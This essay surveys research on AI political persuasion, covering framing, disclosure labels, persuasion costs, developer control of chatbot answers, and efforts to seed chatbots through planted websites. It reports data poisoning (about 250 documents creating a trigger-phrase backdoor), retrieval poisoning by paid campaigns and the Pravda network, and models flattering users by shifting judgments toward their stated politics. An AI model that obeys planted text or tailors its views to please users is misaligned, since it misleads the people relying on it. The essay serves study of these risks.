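The need to get people's attention also limits how much money AI can save a campaign, even though generating text costs almost nothing. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. According to PsyPost, the team also concluded from its experiments, the first of which had 5,150 participants, that the difficulty of getting people to engage with political chatbots greatly limits the chatbots' effect.

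Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections tried AI persuasion on real voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* quotes a partner at the Democratic firm Vector Political, who said the firm had sent over 3 million text messages and started over 35,000 conversations. He was impressed that people engaged. About 1 in 100 messages started a conversation, though the share of voters who engaged may be higher because some may have received several messages.

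Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that 1.7% of the voters whom another campaign targeted responded to its chatbot. If the chatbot moved those people by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average shift across everyone it texted would be:

0.017 × 10 = 0.17 points

If 40% of the effect lasted a month, about 0.07 points would remain. A campaign might still find this worth the money in a very close race, because texts are cheap. But people who reply to political texts are probably more interested in politics than those who don't, and may already have firm opinions.

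Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion". Participants volunteer their attention, let the model write long paragraphs and tend to trust it. He adds that people who agree to such a conversation may not hold their beliefs very strongly. He looked for signs of AI persuasion in public life and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of it. He argues that Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted if the advertisements had worked, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

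That is weak evidence about persuasion by language models. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The advertisements also differed from a conversation. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that many of them contained doctored pictures and footage, or scenes that viewers were unlikely to believe. One showed a Democratic candidate defacing a Bible with a crayon. Their failure suggests that voters dislike crude fakes, but it is little evidence of how well a good argument would have worked.

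The record of foreign influence operations fits the attention argument better. Tadepalli notes that OpenAI's first report on such operations covered five, none of which scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. CNA reports that before the midterms, the analysis firm Graphika found that three China-linked groups of accounts on X got most of their attention from within their own circles. These are only the operations that investigators caught, though, and one of CNA's experts warned that others may come to light much later or never.

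*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a preprint by political scientists, predicts that such limits will last. It predicts that most people will continue to follow little political news however widely they use AI, and that AI will reinforce what people already read and do more than it changes how they understand politics. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed.

### Where attention comes free

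The attention argument is strongest for messages from strangers. Someone who opens a chatbot to ask a question is already paying attention. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from a technology policy centre at Princeton, reports that between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is asked, and that 65% say they see AI summaries in search engines at least sometimes. Participants in the *Science* study stayed for seven turns on average, although they could have left after two and still been paid.

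AI also already has people's attention when they use it for work. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* ("AI Imperceptibly Manipulates Our Decisions"), an article on a Ukrainian news site, describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave 50 professional analysts a statistical task to do with Claude Code, its programming agent. They had to judge whether an advisory programme for a fictional farm cooperative had raised productivity and should be expanded.

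The task involved four choices, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to compare, each with two defensible options. A coin toss, which the researchers kept secret from the analysts, decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue persuasively for that option without distorting the data, and to give it up if the evidence supported the other one.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip decided which option the agent favoured, so they would have matched it about 50% of the time if it had no influence. Analysts who started with a view changed it in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed. Among the analysts, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, but only 15% openly said so.

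Anthropic had deliberately made the agents' preferences strong, so everyday influence may be smaller. The cooperative was also fictional, so the analysts had no political loyalties at stake. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation, where the analysts had numbers and a threshold to guide them. Expansion was backed by 54% of analysts when the agent supported it and 36% when the agent opposed it. But deciding what to measure is close to what Entman calls defining the problem, and analysts can pass that definition on in reports to officials who never used the chatbot. Hayek's intermediaries spread ideas in much the same way. A framing that persuades the people who write reports and lesson plans can have influence without getting the whole public's attention.

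### Effects too slow or too widespread to show up

Cultural framings can take decades to spread, so a critic of the eight-week experiment could say that it ended before anything important would have happened. Whether small effects build up depends on how quickly they fade. Suppose each eight-week period adds a shift a, and a share r of the accumulated shift survives to the end of the next period. After many periods the total approaches:

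a / (1 − r)

With Kalla's estimate of 0.034 for a, the long-run total depends on r. If 40% of an effect survives each month, as in the *Science* study, about 16% survives two months, and the total levels off at about 0.04 standard deviations, hardly more than the first eight weeks produced. If 90% survived each period, the total would approach 0.34, nearly the effect of an open conversation, without anyone having noticed a persuasive conversation.

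Evidence from single conversations suggests that the persuasive effect fades quickly. But participants in those studies went back to friends and newspapers that had not changed. When a frame is widely shared, other people repeat it, which could slow the fading a great deal. No experiment has yet measured r for a frame that the people around the participant are also taking up.

Randomized experiments can also miss the effect of a slant that reaches both groups. Kalla compared people who had a stealthily persuasive chatbot with people who had an ordinary one. If ordinary chatbots also have a slant, both groups were exposed to it, so the comparison can't measure its effect. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default accounts of history left readers slightly further to the left than Wikipedia's did, which suggests that such slants exist. To detect their effect over years, researchers would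 need a group of people who avoided both chatbots and the writing of everyone who uses them, and such a group is becoming hard to find.

This reply also has a weakness, because nobody has shown that an effect exists if it is too slow and widespread to measure. Researchers could test the idea by looking for traces of the effect, for instance by checking whether regions or professions that adopted chatbots early began to describe an issue in the terms that models tend to use before others did.

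### When frames compete

Over those eight weeks, Kalla's participants also read the news and talked to other people, so the hidden chatbot was only one of several influences on them. The rally experiment by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley gave each person one frame, either free speech or public order, but people in a town expecting a Klan march would hear both.

The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied such contests in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). They used two issues, an extremist group's right to hold a rally and a plan to manage urban growth. They first had people judge how strong various frames were, then varied which frames each participant saw and how often.

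Framing researchers often describe an attitude as a weighted average. If v is how favourable a consideration is and w is the weight a person gives it, then:

attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂

Suppose someone would rate her support for a rally at 90 out of 100 if she considered only free speech, and at 10 if she considered only public order. If she weighs the two equally, her support is 50. A free speech frame that raises the weight of free speech to 0.65 raises her support to 0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 10 = 62. An equally strong public order frame lowers it to 38. If she sees both frames, the weights return to 0.5 each and her support returns to 50.

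Chong and Druckman found roughly this pattern. Opposing frames of equal strength tended to cancel out, leaving opinion near where it would have been without either. When people saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, opinion usually moved toward the strong one, and the weak one sometimes backfired, pushing people away from the position it supported. A frame's strength mattered more than how often people saw it.

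This makes it harder to win a debate by having a model produce thousands of versions of the same argument. A campaign also gains less from a model when its opponent can use the same one. If each side's chatbot moves people by 10 points when used alone, both sides may pay for the technology and gain no ground. The measured advantage of AI over human persuaders is most useful to a side whose opponents are absent, slow or poorly funded.

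People can still change their views when opposing frames cancel out on average. When Sniderman and Theriault presented both sides of an issue, people tended to choose the position that fitted their principles. Two people who would each have followed a single frame may therefore move apart after hearing both, while the average stays at 50.

The timing of the frames matters too. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message because the earlier one had faded, but those who had thought carefully about the first message kept the opinion they had formed. A chatbot that someone consults just before voting could therefore have an advantage over frames they heard months earlier.

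A chatbot might also expose its users to fewer competing arguments. The CITP researchers had 160 ChatGPT users ask election questions in their own accounts just before the midterms, with the memory feature on and off. With memory on, answers leaned 0.10 standard deviations further towards the user's own party. The difference seemed to come from emphasis rather than tone or sources. ChatGPT recommended a vote in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary, and the lean is tiny, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, but it would tend to reinforce users' existing opinions.

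Competition between two frames doesn't introduce options that both omit, such as negotiation in the American debate over Kuwait. A thinker can be influential by changing which positions compete. If rival campaigns draft their messages with models that frame a housing shortage in the same few ways, their arguments could cancel out and still leave the public with the same narrow choice.

### Telling people that the author is a machine

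An AI label is the simplest way to warn people about machine persuasion, and lawmakers have begun to require labels in some settings. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports on an experiment by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes or importing medicines. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI system had written the arguments, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote them.

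Support for the policies moved by nearly 10 percentage points on average, with no meaningful difference between the groups. More than 90% of the readers who saw a label believed it, so doubt about the labels doesn't explain the similar results.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot about one of 60 policies, chosen because AI had been fairly persuasive on them in the *Science* study. Everyone used the same chatbot, but what the survey page disclosed about it varied. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label before and during the chat. It rose by only 6.3 points when people saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the position it would argue, the method it would use and an order to conceal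 its aim.

People learned almost nothing new from the label, because 98% to 99% of each group knew they had talked to an AI. In the group without a label, 29.5% remembered seeing one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out that the label changed persuasion by more than 3.7 points in either direction. They can't say which part of the longer disclosure reduced persuasion, because people learned the aim, the method and the concealment at once. Learning that the AI was told to hide something might put people on guard more than learning its purpose would.

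### Warnings about bias and persuasion

A warning can reduce persuasion even if it doesn't reveal a chatbot's instructions. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held views that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, had three rounds of conversation to change their minds.

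Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The strongest version added a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. In this group, agreement with the misconception fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.20 points among people who had read nothing, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%.

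People who had read the strong warning stayed engaged in the conversation, writing more and arguing back more. They were also less persuaded than people who had read about a general bias that AI companies try to correct, which suggests that people cared whose side the bias favoured.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a few sentences of general advice reduced AI's effect on people's attitudes by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Orchinik and Rand warned people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade, and that they may present only one side. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy and Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions. Adding which side the model would argue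 to the warning made no clear difference.

The 48% figure depends on how the results are averaged. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved by about 8 points on average, and warnings reduced that change by about 2 points, or only a quarter. The two methods give different weights to studies in which people moved a little and studies in which they moved a lot. But a quarter may understate how much the warnings reduced persuasion. The models mostly argued against people's existing views, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer again, so some of the 8 points may have come from this drift, which a warning couldn't have prevented.

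| What people learned | Participants in the study | Change in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote the message | 1,601 | No clear change |
| Their chat partner was an AI | 1,500 | No clear change |
| Their chat partner was an AI, and these were its instructions | 1,500 | About −50% |
| The model was biased against their party | 2,144 | −28% |
| Someone can prompt a model to persuade | 3,208 | −48% |

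The percentages come from different models, topics and countries, so their order means little. The contrast between the first two rows and the rest is more reliable, especially since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found it in a single experiment.

Warnings also have drawbacks. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot argued for the consensus among economists, so their warning helped people keep their misconceptions. It also slightly reduced general trust in AI, whereas Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust. Outside experiments, a politician can warn supporters about a chatbot's bias whenever it contradicts her, whether or not the warning is fair. As parties do this more often, AI may become less persuasive, whether its arguments are good or bad.

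### Why a motive matters more than a label

A reader who learns that the author is an AI still doesn't know whether it chose its facts to inform or to persuade, which affects how strong they are as evidence. Suppose 80% of the relevant facts would favour a policy if it were good, and 40% if it were bad. If a neutral adviser picks five facts at random, they are (0.8/0.4)⁵ = 32 times as likely to all favour the policy if it is good as if it is bad, so five favourable facts from that adviser are strong evidence. An advocate could find five favourable facts in either case, so the same list from an advocate is hardly evidence at all.

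This would particularly weaken AI's persuasiveness if its advantage comes from the number of claims it can make. It may also explain why disclosure halves the effect without eliminating it, since readers can still learn something from each fact. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants argued back more in their own minds after seeing the instructions, and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. But they were asked about these reactions after giving their final opinion on the policy, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain.

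Some people may be more willing to listen if they believe an AI wrote the argument. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) describes four experiments by Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek. Participants read an argument against their own position, such as a case against vaccination for someone who supported it. Everyone read the same text, but some believed a person had written it and others believed an AI had. Those who believed it came from AI were more open to it and more willing to share it or look for more information. They also felt less hostile towards the other side. They considered AI better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them.

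This need not conflict with the label experiments, because being open to an argument is different from agreeing with it. Everyone in those experiments had to read the argument, so a label that made people more willing to start reading would have had no effect. Outside an experiment, people can choose not to read, and such a label might gain an argument some of the attention that Simon thinks is scarce.

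Researchers who had tested ChatGPT's persuasiveness wrote in Tech Policy Press that if it depends on seeming objective, it could weaken as public attitudes change. They found little evidence that people were persuaded because the source was an AI. But the results on bias and motive suggest that the concern is partly right. People can be persuaded by a source they know is an AI, as long as they don't think it has taken a side against them.

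Influential thinkers usually don't have the advantage of a hidden motive. The *Communist Manifesto* was openly partisan, so Marx had to persuade readers who knew what he wanted. None of these experiments disclosed a human persuader's motive in the same way, so we can't tell whether disclosure reduces a model's persuasiveness more than a person's.

### Distaste for AI campaigning

The public is less welcoming of campaign outreach from an AI than from a human. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 Americans and 1,800 Britons to imagine that a campaign contacted them about an issue they considered very important. The campaign used either a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, to either inform or persuade them.

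In both countries, people found the AI outreach less acceptable, less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom to form opinions. They also said it would make them trust the organisation less and avoid its campaigns in future. Outreach that aimed to persuade drew similar objections. But AI did not consistently make people less interested in taking part in the conversation, so their disapproval might not keep them from replying.

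These were reactions to an imagined encounter, so people may behave differently when a friendly message arrives. In the charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants enjoyed talking to the AI more than to professional canvassers. But they hadn't been told which was which, so a campaign that discloses its chatbot can't count on the same goodwill. People who were shown a chatbot's instructions by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also judged the campaign behind it more harshly and favoured stronger penalties for it.

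Campaigns therefore have reason to say as little as the law allows about what their chatbots are for. Even full disclosure reaches only the person talking to the chatbot. If she later tells a neighbour that the housing shortage is really caused by landlords leaving flats empty, he hears it from someone he knows, without being told that it came from a chatbot or what the campaign wanted.

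## Who gains power if AI shapes how people see issues?

If a chatbot's account of the housing shortage spreads from its user to the neighbours, who benefits, if anyone, depends on how the idea got into the chatbot. A campaign may have paid for the conversation, or the developer may have built the slant into the model's ordinary answers. An outsider may have planted the idea in web pages that the model reads. Or the model may be repeating what earlier models wrote, without anyone having chosen the idea.

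There is good evidence that people are trying the first three. There is much less evidence that any of them has changed how a whole public sees an issue, and the last is mostly theoretical.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns and governments have long paid for persuasion. If AI made it much cheaper, power would shift towards them, or towards groups that previously couldn't afford it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a chatbot persuades a voter for between half and three quarters of what advertising costs, the figure Simon cites.

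In a survey experiment on 5,198 Americans, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later. The researchers then looked at three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot and calculated what each conversation cost.

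| How the team found people | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a site for paid survey participants | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is the cost of a conversation divided by 0.05, because a lasting effect of 5 points means one new supporter for every 20 conversations. For advertising, Chen and colleagues took a price of 5 cents per view. They assumed that a real YouTube advertisement has only 1% of the effect it has in a survey, where people have to pay attention:

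0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100

The comparison depends heavily on the assumption that advertisements keep only 1% of their effect outside a survey. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts the team asked, and the median was 14%. The team assumed that chatbots keep 100% of their effect, although the transcripts suggested that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less engaged than the paid participants. If advertisements keep a share x of their effect, persuading a voter costs 1/x dollars, so advertising is cheaper than chatbots once x passes about 2%. At 14%, it costs about $7 per persuaded voter. Newer chatbots are more persuasive than the ones in this study, but they would need to be about seven times as persuasive as those to match that price.

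A "persuaded voter" here is also just a person who has come to support one tuition policy, and who may vote as before.

The audience is small too. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters, or 5%. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement that offered a reward, and 73 wrote at least two messages. With that response rate and the same 5% gain, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 supporters, spread across the whole country. Because so few people engage, cheap AI persuasion looks for now like a small addition for organisations that already buy advertising.

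Governments are also buying AI persuasion services. The Intercept (2026) examined a filing on Israel's contract with a firm run by Brad Parscale, Donald Trump's former campaign manager. Companies including SparkFire, an AI chatbot company that runs a mass texting campaign, received millions of dollars in connection with the contract. The payments show that a state wants the service, but they aren't evidence that it works.

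### What an elite would do with cheap persuasion

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, supposes that persuasion does work and keeps getting cheaper, and asks what opinions a ruling group would then want the public to hold. His answer, surprisingly, is that it would often want the public evenly split. In the model, each period goes as follows:

1. Circumstances determine which of two policies the elite wants. Its motives may be selfish or public-spirited.
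2. The elite can pay to change the share of the public that supports each policy. Large changes cost disproportionately more than small ones.
3. The policy with majority support takes effect. If support is exactly 50%, the elite chooses.
4. Opinion stays where the elite left it until the next period, when circumstances may favour the other policy.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In each of two periods, the elite gains 100 if it gets the policy it wants, and moving public opinion by x percentage points costs it x²/4. The elite is equally likely to want each policy in the second period. Currently, 65% of the public supports what the elite wants.

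If the elite does nothing, there is a 50% chance that it will have to move opinion by 15 points next time. That would cost 56, so the expected cost is 28. If it instead spends about 6 now to lower support to 60%, the possible cost next time falls to 25, and the expected total, including the 6, is about 19. The elite can therefore expect to save money by weakening a majority that agrees with it, because it may soon need that majority to change its mind. Kunievsky calls this the "polarization pull".

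Cheaper persuasion makes such interference worthwhile in more situations. If support starts at 75%, the elite's best available move would bring an average loss of 52. Leaving opinion alone means an even chance of losing the next policy, but the average loss is only 50, so the elite does not interfere. If the price of persuasion halves, the average loss is 26 from lowering support to about 67% and 39 from waiting, so the elite interferes.

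Now suppose there are two elites that always want opposite policies and take turns in power. An even split is risky for the elite in power, because its rival can tip the majority at almost no cost. It may prefer to push opinion far enough to one side that the rival won't pay to bring it back. In the example, that point is 70%, because moving opinion 20 points back to an even split costs 100, the full value of the policy. If persuasion cost half as much, the point would be about 78%, so cheaper persuasion could produce a more united public. But if persuasion becomes so cheap that either elite can reverse any majority, a large majority no longer protects the elite in power. In Kunievsky's simulations, opinion then converges on an even split.

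This argument is based on incentives, not data from any real government, and some of its assumptions are doubtful. The model assumes that only the elite in power can persuade anyone. It also assumes that opinions stay the same between periods, but most of the shift that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had faded when they checked again months later. An elite that wanted a divided public might therefore have to keep persuading people. "Polarisation" in the model means an even division on one question, which need not involve any hostility. The model also takes the two policies as given, so it leaves out the power to decide what the choice is about.

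### Developers and the default answer

AI developers already have an audience, so they don't need to buy attention. In October 2025, OpenAI said that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. When any of them asks about politics, what the answer emphasizes depends partly on OpenAI's decisions. Developers choose the training text, decide which answers to reward during tuning, and write the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Retraining a model takes weeks or months, but an employee can rewrite a system prompt in minutes.

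The best-documented cases of an owner changing a model's political answers involve Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. In May 2025, Grok started raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said somebody had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's system prompts.

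In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation. Musk called the response idiotic and promised to fix it, and the next day a new version answered low birth rates. The New York Times, which reported the exchange, also put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third.

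The owner replaced misinformation with birth rates overnight for every user, which changed what Entman would call the definition of the problem. But this control was crude. In the same month, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and within days it was praising Hitler and the company withdrew the instruction.

Governments can also pressure developers. DiGiuseppe and Robison note that Trump has often called AI "woke" and has issued an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". The July 2025 order requires federal agencies to buy only models that meet its standard of ideological neutrality. It doesn't cover what companies sell to the public, but a company may not want to maintain two versions of its model. China has gone further since 2023, requiring public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

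A model's country of origin can affect its answers. In *When chatbots become 'answer engines'*, Mehmeti (2026) tested ChatGPT, China's DeepSeek and Russia's Alice on 100 questions about Kosovo, the Balkan wars, Crimea and similar disputes. ChatGPT and DeepSeek were mostly accurate and often worded their answers alike. Alice refused the most questions and differed most from the others in wording and emphasis. The study did not establish that any developer had coordinated with political actors, and training on different text could account for some of the variation.

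An AI's default slant can affect its users, as Shu and colleagues found with GPT-4o's accounts of history. *AI can sway your opinion, even when you know it's biased* (The Star, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 2,500 people consulted a biased AI while writing about subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. They tended to move towards the AI's position, even when the researchers had warned them about its bias. Writing may make people more susceptible than reading does, because a writer who accepts a suggestion presents the argument as her own.

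### Does everyone get the same push?

A developer gains little power over opinion if its model just agrees with each user. Researchers at the State University of Campinas in Brazil tested 21 models on 112 statements about Brazilian politics. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color reports that the models answered first without knowing anything about the user, then again after being told that the user was on the left or on the right. Without that information, 20 models gave answers on the left of the researchers' scale, though several were close to the centre, and only Grok 4.1 was on the right. When told the user's politics, all 21 moved towards the user's side.

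The changes were largest for Google's Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano, and smallest for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3.2. Zanoni Dias, one of the researchers, stresses that the models changed their judgments, not just their tone. The likely cause is tuning on human ratings, since people tend to rate agreement highly.

A flattering model spreads no single view, which is a serious objection to the idea that developers will lead a billion people to the same opinion. It may instead harden the opinions people already hold, the danger La Banca emphasizes in an account for São Paulo's research agency. But the study measured models' answers, not users' opinions, and its prompts stated the user's politics, which most people don't mention when they ask a question. Agreeing with fixed statements also differs from framing an issue. A model could tell a left-wing user that police budgets are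 too high and a right-wing user that they are too low, while leading both to think about crime as a question of police budgets.

The wording of a question can also change a model's answer. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested this by changing only contested terms, such as rival names for the same policy or group. The change reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched comparisons for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for three closed models. When the models also had a short biography of the user, the user's stated ideology affected their answers far more than race, gender, age or education did. People who get a term into common use may therefore influence chatbots without having access to the models, because users will type the term into their questions. That favours parties, newspapers and thinkers who already shape the public's vocabulary.

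*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) examines whether models push people in a bad direction by comparing the models' influence with the results of deliberative polls. In these polls, researchers survey a random sample of citizens before and after they read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question competing experts. This standard is attractive because people who disagree about a policy may still accept that deliberation is a fair way to form a view.

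In the experiment, 4,088 Americans each talked with one of six models, either about proposals from earlier deliberative polls or, in the control group, about travel. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone. Across 65 proposals, average opinion tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. The control group showed no such pattern, so the conversations about the proposals probably caused it.

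| | Deliberative polls | Conversations with models |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion on US political issues (standard deviation, 0 to 10 scale) | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | −0.31 | +0.03 |

Unlike the deliberative polls, the conversations didn't bring people's opinions closer together. Opinions became more spread out, but not clearly more than in the control group, so the change could be due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that flattery may explain the difference from the polls, where people meet opponents who won't simply agree with them.

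This is reassuring evidence about default answers to those questions in the United States. It doesn't cover a model whose owner wants it to persuade people, and half of the 12 topics concerned AI chatbots. Experts also chose the polls' briefing material, so a frame they took for granted would go unnoticed if the models' answers shared it.

Competition between companies might limit any one owner's influence, as competition between frames does. But rival models can offset one another only if they lean in different directions, and the same experiment found no reliable differences in how the six models affected opinion. The Campinas results also suggest little variety, with 20 of 21 models starting on the left. However, *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the choice of model significantly affects the slant of answers to everyday political questions. On gun control,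 for example, Grok 4.3 was among the more conservative models and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the more liberal.

If models diverge further, people may choose the one that agrees with them, as many do with newspapers. Opposing slants could then cancel out in the national average while each person still gets a slanted view. Users who ask how to vote may not get a balanced answer anyway. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish study in which all the most popular chatbots tended to favour certain parties.

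### Writing for the chatbots

People who don't own a model can still influence its answers through text, in two ways. Developers may include the text in training data, often through Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and it then affects the next model months later. Or the chatbot may search the web when someone asks a question and base its answer on the pages it finds, so new text can affect answers within days.

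American campaigns have started to work on both. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention*, a political consultant says candidates need to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that helps people run for office, has built a system that tracks what chatbots say about its candidates. One candidate was running for the board of a Denver-area transit district, and the chatbots seemed to have no information about the race. He set up pages for himself and his opponents on Ballotpedia, an election information site, so the site would list the race.

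Voters were probably better off for that. The same method also works for a client who wants chatbots to adopt a particular view. The clearest example is Parscale's work for Israel. He registered his firm, Clock Tower X, under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, an American law that requires people who lobby or campaign for foreign governments to disclose it. Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) reports that the contract is for a national campaign against antisemitism, with at least 80% of the content aimed at young people. The contract also commits the firm to creating websites and content to "deliver GPT framing results". According to the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*, the client will judge the firm partly by "sentiment movement" among the people it reaches. Parscale confirmed to the newspaper that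 he was using websites to influence ChatGPT and Claude, and defended the work as transparent.

Sludge (2026) found in federal filings that the contract began at $6 million and rose to $9 million in a December update. Drop Site, an investigative news outlet, has since put it at $46.5 million. Its reporters asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel was good for the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed one of Parscale's sites as its top source. Microsoft's Copilot also cited his sites.

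That shows the text can reach a chatbot's answer, but one answer isn't enough to measure its effect. Perplexity might have said yes anyway, since many American officials and research institutes hold the same view. To measure the effect, researchers would need to ask the chatbot the same questions many times, both with the sites available and with them blocked. Each site carries a notice that Clock Tower X distributes the material for the State of Israel, but a user who reads only the chatbot's summary may never see it.

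Russia's Pravda network has tried the same thing on a larger scale, publishing millions of articles a year on websites that few people visit. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, academic researchers tested four chatbots with different questions and found such claims in only about 5% of answers. Chatbots mostly cited the network when little else had been written about a subject.

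If that pattern holds generally, outsiders have the most influence over obscure subjects, such as a transit board election or a rumour about one village, and much less over abortion or immigration. Small amounts of planted text can sometimes affect a model. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that about 250 documents could make models of quite different sizes produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. But it is much harder to reframe a subject that fills millions of pages of a model's training data. Little has been written about a new framing at first, so whoever coins a term and publishes the first hundred pages on it could, for a while, supply nearly all of a chatbot's information about it.

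### When nobody chooses the framing

An idea could also gain ground through AI without anyone having planned it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their economies, states and cultures bit by bit, without any AI system seizing power. Their argument about culture has five steps:

1. Beliefs, practices and values compete to spread, and until now they have needed people to carry them.
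2. That need limited the harm they could do. A community with a ruinous belief tended to lose out to its rivals, and the belief disappeared with it.
3. AI systems can increasingly create ideas, pass them on and select among them. Ideas that are easy for these systems to process and reproduce gain an advantage, whether or not they are good for people.
4. AI output returns to the training data of later models, which can reinforce the advantage.
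5. Machines can generate and test new versions of an idea much faster than people can, so societies have less time to learn to resist the harmful ones.

In the milder outcome, people go on making art and arguments, perhaps more than ever, but have less influence over how the culture changes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who produce remarkable work but have little influence in the states they live in. In the extreme outcome, a creed that harms people could survive because machines keep it going. In this account, no party or company gains the power that people lose. Developers may profit for a time, but they eventually lose influence over the culture too.

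The main example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and newspapers wrote about it, so descriptions of Sydney entered later models' training data. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The example supports the fourth step, but it was people who spread the character, because they found it fascinating. Developers have also mostly kept Sydney out of their public products, which suggests that they can still intervene when they notice something they dislike, though a slow drift in how models describe unemployment would be harder to notice.

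The larger argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that AI systems will replace people as the audience that decides which ideas survive, not only as writers. There is little sign of this so far, and the agents on Moltbook mostly ignored one another. The second is that competition will push people into relying on AI even when they dislike the results. The third is that the old protection came from ideas needing people to carry them, which is plausible but hard to test. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) adds that gradual scenarios assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose influence. If that loss of influence also damaged the institutions that fund laboratories and supply electricity, progress might stall.

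Less dramatically, feedback could also strengthen associations that already exist. Jansson (2026), in *The dynamics of cultural systems*, describes culture as a web in which certain ideas tend to occur together. For instance, Americans who believe that people are changing the climate also tend to favour gun regulation, though neither belief implies the other. Language models work partly because they capture such patterns, and Jansson argues that they now influence culture by filtering and recombining what people read.

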